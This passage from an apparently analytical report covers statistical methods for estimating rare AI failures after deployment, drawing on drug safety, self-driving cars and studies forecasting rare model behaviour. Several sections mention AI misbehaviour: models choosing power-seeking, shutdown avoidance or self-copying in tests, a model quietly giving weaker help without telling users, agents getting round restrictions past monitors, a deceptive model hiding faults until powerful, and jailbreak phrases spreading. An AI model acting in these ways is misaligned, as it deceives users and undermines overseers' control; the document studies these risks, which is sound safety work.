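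However, OpenAI gave no figures for this, and it made several changes at about the same time, so the new monitoring could have prevented bad actions even if the training had achieved little. The finding is encouraging, but it comes from a single model used by OpenAI's own employees, with only several weeks of follow-up.

Anthropic's two episodes suggest that a test made from an incident is best at catching the same kind of incident. In April 2026 the company could immediately confirm that the systems behind the 2025 faults were working properly, possibly because it had improved its checks on them. But the new faults were in the coding product built on top of those systems, and the company's evaluations again failed to reproduce them at first.

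### Faults that draw no complaints

Every fault in the table annoyed people enough that they complained, and the developer could undo each one by restoring an earlier setting or repairing some code. A quick correction is good evidence that a fault was visible and reversible. It is almost no evidence about faults that users enjoy or can't detect, because users don't report those, so there is no response time to measure.

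Suppose a model has twenty faults. The developer corrects the ten that users hate within a week each, but the other ten, which users like or don't notice, remain for years. The developer can truthfully report that it typically corrects a known fault within a week, and that figure would be the same if there were a hundred hidden faults. The drug figures have a similar gap, because they cover only the 462 drugs that were withdrawn and leave out harmful drugs that no country ever withdrew.

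Users may be unable to tell when a model is giving them worse help, as a disagreement over Fable 5 shows. Anthropic's safety document disclosed that the model would recognise requests aimed at developing the most advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. This was a deliberate restriction rather than a fault. Willison (2026) noted on 11 June, two days after the release, that Anthropic had agreed to make the restriction visible after an outcry. People objected so soon because they had read about it. A researcher who only saw weaker answers could easily have blamed the difficulty of the problem or her own instructions.

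Downing's study suggests a better measure than the speed of correction. It started from all 222 approved drugs, including the 151 that had no safety event, so readers can see how long each group went without one and how closely the regulator was looking. A developer could similarly publish a list of every change it makes to a model, with the amount of use that followed, the checks it ran and any fault it found. Six months without complaints about an update would be stronger evidence that it works well if someone had also tested whether the model flatters users, and very weak evidence if the only check had been whether users liked it.

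## Rare harms

How much a clean record proves depends on how many chances the harm had to occur. Six months without the harm is strong evidence that it is rare if a million people used the product, but weak evidence if only fifty did. Medical researchers use a formula called the rule of three. If a harm has not occurred in n cases, its true rate is probably no higher than 3 in n.

### The rule of three

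If a drug harms each patient independently with probability p, the chance that n patients are all unharmed is (1 − p)^n. When no patient is harmed, statisticians usually reject values of p that would give that result less than 5% of the time. The cutoff is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one case would be more than 95%.

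In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the formula for groups of more than 30 patients. They meant it as a reminder to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 60 operations and no deaths has shown only that the death rate is probably below 5%.

The table applies the rule to samples of various sizes, supposing in each case that the harm never occurred.

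| Sample without a single case | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 333 patients (median for rare-disease medicines in the EU) | 1 in 111 |
| 3,000 patients (a fairly large set of drug trials) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 120,000 coding tasks (OpenAI's replay of staff work) | 1 in 40,000 |
| 700,000 conversations (OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.4 in use) | 4.3 per million |
| 1.3 million conversations (all of OpenAI's study) | 2.3 per million |
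| 30 million conversations | 1 in 10 million |

A rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 1,000 injuries among a million patients. The figure of 2.3 per million is also a little too favorable to OpenAI, because it pools 1.3 million conversations from four models, which makes sense only if all four were equally likely to fail.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million would contain 0.1 such failures on average, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or 9.5%. The developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure to conclude that the failure was rarer than 1 in 10 million. If the model handled 100 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about ten times a day.

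Finding a new kind of failure usually takes more than one case. OpenAI's automated search needed ten, and the researchers also allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure. With 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out only rates above about 29 per million. The limit would have been about 4 per million if one case had been enough and they had allowed for only one new kind.

### Self-driving cars

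An AI developer with a popular chatbot can collect 30 million conversations within a day, but a company that tests self-driving cars has to drive every mile. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. They calculated that a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars travelling day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

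That calculation assumes the best case, in which nobody dies. If the cars killed people as often as human drivers do, and the company wanted to measure the rate to within 20%, it would have to wait for 96 deaths. That would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale. Safer cars would have to be driven even further, because they would cause fewer deaths to count.

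Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Even if no one had died, the total would fall just short of 275 million. Members of the public were already riding in the cars, so these were not test miles.

Common outcomes take far less driving to measure. An independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference far too large to be chance. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles found 82% fewer crashes that caused injury and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or worse. These results make it likely that the cars also kill fewer people, but that conclusion uses injuries as a surrogate endpoint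 for deaths.

The calculation also assumes that the car and how people use it stay the same, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). A company that rewrites its software or expands into a city with snowy winters can't simply add the new miles to the old ones.

### Which rare harms a large user base reveals

Having many users helps most in finding harms that are both rare and distinctive, so spontaneous drug reports can reveal a very rare illness even though they were a poor guide to rofecoxib's heart attacks. Suppose 100,000 people take a drug for a year, and an illness normally affects one person in a million each year. If the drug had no effect, the group would average 0.1 cases, and three or more would occur by chance in only about one in 6,500 such groups. Three reports are therefore enough to justify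 an investigation. Three extra heart attacks would not be noticeable among the 145 or so that would occur anyway.

A regulator can also detect a signal of this kind when most cases go unreported. If the drug caused the rare illness in 1 of every 2,000 patients, 50 people in the group would fall ill. Even if doctors failed to report 94% of those cases, the regulator would still receive three reports.

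Some faults in AI models are just as distinctive. Thai characters almost never appear in the middle of an English reply unless something is wrong, so a single screenshot is good reason for an engineer to look for a bug. Advice to take slightly too much of a medicine is harder to notice, like the heart attacks, because models have always made such mistakes and a few more won't stand out.

Even for a distinctive fault, the rule of three works only if the cases are independent. The requests that Anthropic's servers misdirected in 2025, for instance, tended to come from the same users. Suppose a million conversations come from 20,000 people, and a fault affects either all of a person's conversations or none. The developer then has 20,000 independent trials rather than a million, and if the fault never appears in them, it probably affects fewer than 1 in about 6,700 people. Outside events can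 also cause clustering. A model that gives dangerous advice only during an earthquake could cause no harm for months and then fail thousands of people in one afternoon.

The grader also has to detect the harm. If it catches only a share s of real cases, the highest plausible rate after a clean sample is 3/(s × n) rather than 3/n. Anthropic's classifiers once flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group devoted to unrestricted role-play. With a grader that weak, 1.3 million clean conversations would rule out only rates above 7.4 per million, rather than 2.3. The developer doesn't know s for a failure that has never occurred, because it has no real examples to test the grader on. It could write artificial examples and hide them among real conversations, but the real failure might look different.

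Grading enough conversations isn't prohibitively expensive. At the price of running Clio, 30 million would cost around $15,000, though a careful grader would cost more. False alarms are the greater difficulty, because even a small false-alarm rate would make one real case hard to find among thousands of mistaken flags.

### Starting again with each model

Exposure accumulates separately for each version of a model, so the count restarts when a developer replaces one, often within a few months. A version may collect many conversations in that time, but far fewer about any one kind of use. Suppose 5,000 people a day ask a model about taking medicines during pregnancy. In three months the developer would have 450,000 such conversations, and even if none of them contained a failure, the failure rate could still be 1 in 150,000.

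The developer could add the old model's record to the new one's, but only by assuming that the new model is no more likely to fail, which is a poor assumption in the cases that matter. For example, extremist content rose sharply with GPT-5.4, so a clean record for GPT-5.2 would have given too low a limit for GPT-5.4. By contrast, a drug usually keeps the same active ingredient for decades, so reports from its tenth year on the market can still add to those from its first.

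Even within one version, a change to the model's standing instructions or tools restarts the count if it could affect the harm in question.

### When attackers look for the failure

All these calculations assume the future will resemble the past, which is reasonable as long as nobody is trying to cause the harm. Suppose an odd sequence of words makes a model explain how to build a weapon, and ordinary users type it by chance once in 10 million conversations. The developer may see no case for a month. Then somebody finds the sequence and posts it on a forum, and thousands of people use it that evening. The developer's estimate was correct for that month but put no upper limit on the rate afterwards. Drug safety has much less of this problem, because patients don't look for combinations of medicines that will harm them.

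Attackers can also keep trying. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) notes that attackers can automate their attempts, and that an attack that is less likely than another to work on the first try can be more likely to work at least once over many tries.

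Developers therefore search for failures themselves through red-teaming, in which people or other models attack the system to see where it breaks. However, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that red-teaming shows how a model can fail but not how likely the failure is in ordinary use. Testers may find failures that no real user would trigger and miss others that a more patient attacker would find. For misuse, recording how many hours and how much skill the testers needed is probably more informative than estimating a failure rate.

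### Forecasting failures that have not yet appeared

A test that records only whether each answer was harmful discards useful information. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 will usually get the same result on one attempt as a model that always refuses. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic at the time, use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (February 2025) to forecast failures that did not occur in the test.

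The first step is to measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. Models generate text partly at random, so the same query can lead to a refusal one time and instructions for making a poison another time. If 3 of 1,000 answers contain the instructions, the query's elicitation probability is 0.003.

Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The highest probability rises as people send more queries, and Jones and colleagues found that it tends to do so in a regular way. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, or 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000. A tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the worst query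 in 10,000 and about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, or probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A developer that asked each of its 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure, yet it could forecast that a much larger set will contain a query that makes the model fail fairly often.

To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. The reasoning comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values tends towards one of three standard forms, and Jones and colleagues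 assume the Gumbel distribution.

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used small sets of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

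Across all the set sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query came that close. The others must have missed badly, because the average error over all the forecasts was a factor of about 50. But many of the probabilities were so small that even a large proportional error made little practical difference. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release the model.

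Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

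The researchers also tried the method on models acting against their developers' wishes. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But a model may act differently when it has real tools than when it answers multiple-choice questions.

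A deployment can be risky even if each query is unlikely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and when they started from 1,000 queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The study used Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now far behind Anthropic's current ones, so the 86% figure is weak evidence about today's models. The method also assumes that real users ask the same kinds of things as the test queries, in the same proportions, and that attackers don't adjust their queries after seeing what works. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They could check their forecasts only for numbers of queries small enough to test, so the study doesn't show how accurate a forecast for a billion queries would be.

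### What later studies found

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real prompts from WildChat marked as toxic. The score was the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The test covered eleven open models of various sizes, and the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all of them.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain how such an error can arise. Suppose one prompt in 100 million is of a kind that makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. A test with a million prompts will probably contain none of that kind, but 10 billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. The straight line then describes only the common prompts, and fitting it more carefully will not reveal the others. This is a serious problem for safety forecasts, because the worst failures may well come from unusual kinds of request.

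They change the model rather than the forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use, then train the model to make the forecast from the small set more accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3. These results are encouraging, but a model trained this way may still fail unpredictably in ways that the score used in training doesn't measure.

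*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities. The method alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. For example, if the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the original's rate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

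Angell and colleagues also showed that a single answer can mislead. When they asked the open model Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions and took its most probable answer to each, it complied with 1.6%. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. The risk also depended on wording. The model had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading hatred of foreigners, but the most effective of 25 innocent rewordings raised the chance to 28%. A developer that tests only one wording could therefore miss almost all of the risk.

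Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts for unseen questions, but they divided the rewordings at random between the test and the forecast, so the "unseen" questions were often new versions of ones already tested. Forecasting for such questions is much easier than forecasting what a new group of users will ask. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

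Eshra and colleagues avoid that requirement with a method that uses only a model's replies. They break a very rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an absurdly long one, the last has a probability of 1 in 1,000. They tested the method on ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 replies for an estimate. However, a formula generates the prompts, so the results can be used to compare models under the same artificial conditions but not to estimate how often the problem occurs among real users. For the two commercial models, the study covered only overly long replies, which waste money but are far from catastrophic.

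### Sampling the riskiest conversations

A developer with real conversations can also sample the risky ones more heavily, which OpenAI's researchers suggest as a future improvement to deployment simulation. Suppose 1% of conversations concern weapons, poisons or self-harm, and these contain 90% of the failures. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 10 million, the rate within this group is 9 per million. A random sample of a million conversations would contain 0.1 failures on average, while a million from the risky group would contain nine. The developer then multiplies the group's rate by 1% to get its contribution to the overall rate, since the uncorrected figure would make the failure look 90 times as common as it is.

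*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same idea to tests that models almost always pass. By concentrating on the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, it estimates error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate.

Weighting improves the estimate only for the groups that the developer samples well. In the example, the other 99% of conversations contain a tenth of the failures. If the developer grades 100,000 of these and finds no failures, then by the rule of three their failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which is 300 times the overall rate the developer was trying to measure. To rule out a hidden problem among ordinary conversations, the developer would still have to grade tens of millions of them.

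Importance sampling has a similar weakness, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. An altered model may produce many insults but almost no instructions for poisons, even though the original occasionally produces both. Most samples will then contain no poison instructions and give too low an estimate, while the occasional sample that contains one will give an enormous estimate. The estimate can therefore be inaccurate even when the sample contains many failures.

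Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They have it begin many answers, use its internal activity to estimate which openings are most likely to end in the rare failure, and sample more continuations of those. This is more efficient than ordinary sampling, but it depends on the internal signals identifying the right openings.

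Another objection, from Schwarzer and Niekum, is that provoking many severe failures can be dangerous even during a test. An altered model that writes insults does little damage, but an agent steered towards sabotage needs to be kept well away from real systems.

Weighting cannot correct for a grader that cannot detect the harm, because the grader will pass every example, however many are sampled. It also cannot account for requests that people will make only once a new model can do more, because the old logs contain none of them. For such risks, OpenAI's researchers recommend other tests that target them directly.

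## Irreversible harms and harms outside monitored use

A developer that can't rule out a rare fault before release can still hope to correct it quickly afterwards. The number of times the fault occurs is roughly its rate multiplied by daily use and by the number of days before it is corrected. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations with a model that handles a billion a day. If the developer corrects it in four days, the time Anthropic took to reverse its instruction to be brief, the fault will have occurred about 40,000 times.

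Many people use a model before a fault is corrected, which reduces the advantage of fast correction. A drug that injures 1 in 1,000 of its million patients each year would take forty years to injure 40,000 people. If a model fault affected 40,000 replies before it was corrected, the harm would depend on the fault. Wrong doses would probably put some people in hospital, while stray characters would only waste a little time.

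Cutting the four days to one would prevent 30,000 of the 40,000 events, so a fast response is very valuable against faults that repeat, but it would not help if the first event were a catastrophe. Suppose a disastrous failure occurs once in 10 billion conversations. With a billion conversations a day, the chance of at least one such failure within a month is about 95%. That chance would be the same whether the developer needed a minute or a year to shut the model down, because it would have no reason to act until the disaster had happened. Only a lower failure rate or less use would reduce the chance. With a hundredth of the use, it would be about 3%.

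### Permanent for one person or for everyone

The malformations caused by thalidomide were permanent, but withdrawing the drug protected children conceived later. Similarly, nobody can undo a death that follows a chatbot's bad advice, but the developer can still correct the model for everyone else. Feedback can prevent further harms of this kind, but only after some people have been harmed.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect (one person, a group or all of humanity) and by whether those people can recover. He calls a risk "endurable" if they can recover and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. A stolen car and a national recession are endurable, while a person's death and the genocide of a people are terminal. An existential risk is terminal for all of humanity, because it would end intelligent life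 that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could achieve.

Harms also differ in whether they happen separately or together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same model to check prescriptions, and at each hospital the check fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, about one hospital has a failure each day, and the developer soon has several cases to study. If an unusual input instead breaks the model everywhere at once, the checks work for nearly three years on average and then fail at all 1,000 hospitals on the same day. Both cases average one failure a day, but in the second, the first year's log would probably show no failures, and when the checks did fail, no hospital could send its patients to a neighbour.

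Patients' reactions to a drug are mostly independent of each other, except in cases such as a contaminated batch. AI failures are more likely to be correlated, because a few models serve so many customers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that an attacker who finds a weakness in one model can exploit every application that relies on it, much as computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a reason not to confine powerful AI to a few companies. A wider variety of models would make a simultaneous failure less likely, but there would be more models to monitor.

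### The case against learning from use

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Evidence about the risks of AI emerges slowly while the models improve quickly. Governments that act early may commit to measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Bostrom argues that humanity can't wait for an existential catastrophe to happen before acting on the risk. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, because enough of them survived each disaster to do better next time. After an existential catastrophe, there would be "no opportunity to learn from errors", so humanity would have to foresee such threats and pay to prevent them without ever having seen one.

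Bostrom gives the first atomic bomb as an example. Before the test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This later proved to be physically impossible, but he counts it as a risk at the time because people have to decide based on what they know. The evidence had to come from calculation, because if the worry had been right, the test itself would have caused the catastrophe.

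The argument is sound for harms that really are existential, but it leaves open which AI harms those are. It also depends on foresight, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has much of it. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and estimates of their risk often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good objection to precise probabilities, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

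The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) make a milder case for caution in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. They give the example of secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove chatbots even if they clearly harm learning.

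The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that none is coming. Suppose people initially thought there was a 20% chance that a disaster would ever happen, and that if it did, it would take five years on average. After five years without one, they would lower the 20% to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage, and speed up once it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. They also suggest that governments could temporarily ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

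They find that a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly, partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay at the start gives up relatively little value.

This result depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's stated assumption that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Under that assumption, society can learn just by waiting.

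### The case for learning from use

In his model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes the opposite: only use can reveal harm, and wider use is more likely to reveal it.

A small example shows how learning from use can justify accepting a small expected loss at first. Suppose a year of using a new AI brings a benefit of 1, but does damage of 4 if the AI is harmful, and there is a 30% chance that it is. The first year's expected result is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so a planner who looked only at that year would refuse. But in Gans's model, a year of full use shows for certain whether the AI is harmful. People then stop using a harmful AI and keep using a harmless one, whose second-year benefit the planner values at 0.9 because it comes later. The second year is therefore worth an expected 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, which brings the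 total to +0.43.

If they can't stop, the second year is as bad as the first, and the total is −0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.38. With the same benefits, damage and probabilities, full use is a good idea only when it is reversible. Gans finds that starting with limited use can be best in the irreversible case.

The two models make different assumptions about where knowledge of harms comes from, and each assumption is right for some harms. Laboratory testers can find out whether an AI model can break into a well-protected network, but they are much less likely to discover that a million lonely people will come to depend on it. Gans's assumption that full use reveals every harm is too optimistic, though, because users enjoy some faults and never notice others. For such faults, a year of use could leave the planner with no new information and a false sense of safety.

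Neither model covers extinction. Both assume that people are still there after the disaster, counting the damage and deciding what to do next.

OpenAI's policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is close to Gans's argument. OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once imagined advanced AI arriving in a single sudden jump. It therefore treated early systems with great caution and at first withheld GPT-2, which is primitive by today's standards. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and thinks it can learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

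OpenAI's experience supports this view. *Language model safety and misuse* reports that after two years of giving outside developers access to its early models, the company concluded that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. It could hardly have learned this without observing how people used the models. But it could learn only about the misuse it detected, and a capable spy is harder to detect than a spammer.

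Iterative deployment depends on each model being only slightly more capable than the last, so that the worst new failure should be only slightly worse than failures people have already survived. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that a future model might be too risky to release in the usual way. OpenAI could then give the model only to trusted users, or keep it and release tools or technologies that the model had developed.

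Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They think it is very hard to identify the risks of AI in advance, so they want governments to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They expect the best defences to be outside the model. Email filters can stop a phishing message whoever wrote it, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders whether or not a customer got help from AI.

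Their later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), uses computer security as a precedent. When worms spread across the early internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, software companies improved their browsers, operating systems and updates, and paid people to report weaknesses. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

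This is a good precedent for attacks that cause repairable damage. It is much less reassuring about a pandemic, and it doesn't apply to a disaster that nobody survives. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that a catastrophically misaligned system, one that acts against its developer's or user's intent, would show signs of misalignment much earlier.

### Near-misses

They argue that a system has to work reliably on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. Their example is a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

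This is the best reply to Bostrom, because people could learn from smaller failures instead of from the catastrophe itself. *Existential Risks* contains an example. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally made one that killed every mouse it infected. No human was in danger, but the accident suggested that a similar change could make smallpox deadlier. The researchers quickly published their work, which showed that a warning can also help the wrong people.

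Engineers in dangerous industries have long studied near-misses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes their belief that organisations can often anticipate and avoid catastrophic accidents by learning from smaller ones, and recommends that auditors of AI companies check whether those companies do the same. In the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear regulators set up a programme to study accident precursors systematically, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

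According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the programme scores each event by the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong. Suppose a reactor's main cooling system fails and the backup starts normally. If the backup fails one time in 1,000, and nothing else could have cooled the core, the score is 1 in 1,000. An event with a score of 1 in 20 would be far more alarming, even though the core is undamaged in both cases. The NRC set itself the goal of no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC, 1999).

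To calculate the score, the regulator's staff match the failures they observed to accident sequences in a model of the plant, so they need to know in advance how a meltdown would happen. There is no agreed model of this kind for AI. If a monitor stops an agent trying to get round a restriction, the developer can record the attempt but can't calculate how close it came to disaster. To do so, the developer would have to know how often the monitor misses such attempts and what the agent would have done next.

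*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists several barriers between a dangerous ability and permanent harm to humanity. The system may lack the necessary permissions, the developer may never deploy the ability, someone may contain the failure, and enough people and institutions may survive even a widespread catastrophe. As a rough measure, a developer could report how many of these barriers remained after each incident. That would be more useful than calling every incident a "warning shot", though the barriers differ between kinds of disaster.

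Near-misses are also more useful as warnings when they are much more common than disasters. Suppose there are 100 near-misses for each disaster, and they come in random order. The chance that a disaster comes first is about 1%, and a society that needs five warnings before it acts has about a 5% chance of suffering a disaster before the fifth. If near-misses and disasters were equally common, those chances would be 50% and 97%.

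Some failures may not be preceded by a near-miss. If no earlier model could do something dangerous, none can have come close to doing it. A terrorist who succeeds at the first attempt gives no warning, and the preparations may look like ordinary biology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that humanity could also lose control of its future gradually and permanently without any single catastrophe, so there would be no event to narrowly avoid.

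The hardest case is a deceptive model, which might behave well in every minor task and cause harm only once it had enough power to succeed. The paperclip argument would then fail, because the model's good behaviour in small tasks would be part of the deception. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect it. They also assume that organisations will be slow to give AI important work. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that assumption and the claim that people could control advanced AI without making sure it had the right goals. If companies do hand over important work quickly, a system may skip most of the small tasks in which its faults would have appeared.

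Someone also has to act on the warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a race between AI developers to argue that a limited disaster would do little to slow the race. If a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, learning that it would be worse than they thought makes leading and following less attractive by the same amount, so each developer still prefers to lead. In the model, a disaster slows the race only if it leads governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers pay for the damage.

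That exception is large. Thalidomide led governments to change the rules for every drug company, and in June 2026 the American government had Fable 5 shut down within hours based on a laboratory finding. A visible near-miss would probably produce some response, but whether that response would come quickly or address the right danger is much less certain.

### Open and stolen models

Learning from near-misses also requires somebody to see them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. The developer then has no conversations to sample, and it knows neither the number of harms nor the exposure, meaning how much people use the model.

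The developer also can't recall a model that people have downloaded. When a regulator withdraws a drug, the remaining tablets run out or expire, but a file can be copied indefinitely, so the number of days in the calculation of harm before correction has no upper limit. The developer can publish a better version, and most people will probably switch to it, but someone who likes the old version because of its fault has no reason to. Users can also retrain a downloaded model, which may remove its safeguards.

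*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to govern AI models in use, including monitoring. Large providers already run the basic technology for fifteen of them, but none is adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. Retraining defeats the safeguards inside a model, though controls outside it, such as those of the platform it runs on, can survive. Ansari also cites work implying that rules aimed only at big cloud companies will leave the use of open-weight models ungoverned.

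Monitoring hosted models can give some warning of how open ones might be misused. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that publicly available models were a few months at most behind the most capable ones. If a developer finds that criminals are using its new hosted model in a new kind of fraud, banks have roughly that long before criminals can do the same with a model nobody monitors. The warning is useful only if the developer publishes it quickly and the banks act on it.

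Open weights also help safety research because anyone can study the model, including researchers who would be refused access to a company's own models. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments consider how each policy affects the supply of evidence. They acknowledge that this can favour either kind of model, since open models are easier to study but harder to monitor than hosted ones.

A stolen model is at least as hard to follow. The thief can run it in secret, won't publish anything about it, and may have taken a version without safeguards. The developer might not know about the theft. If someone instead copies a model by training another on its answers, the developer may detect the suspicious questions in its logs, but it still can't see what people do with the copy. California's law requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury.

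Evidence of harm from open or stolen models has to come from police forces, hospitals and companies that investigate break-ins, and they often can't tell which model was involved.

### Models used inside the company

Developers also use new models before releasing them. Far fewer people use the models at this stage than after a release, but the models may have access to the company's code and computers and may be more capable than any available to the public. In July 2026, models that OpenAI had not yet released caused a security incident affecting Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI discusses the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

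Developers can easily monitor their own internal use of a model if they choose to, unlike use of an open or stolen model. OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity.

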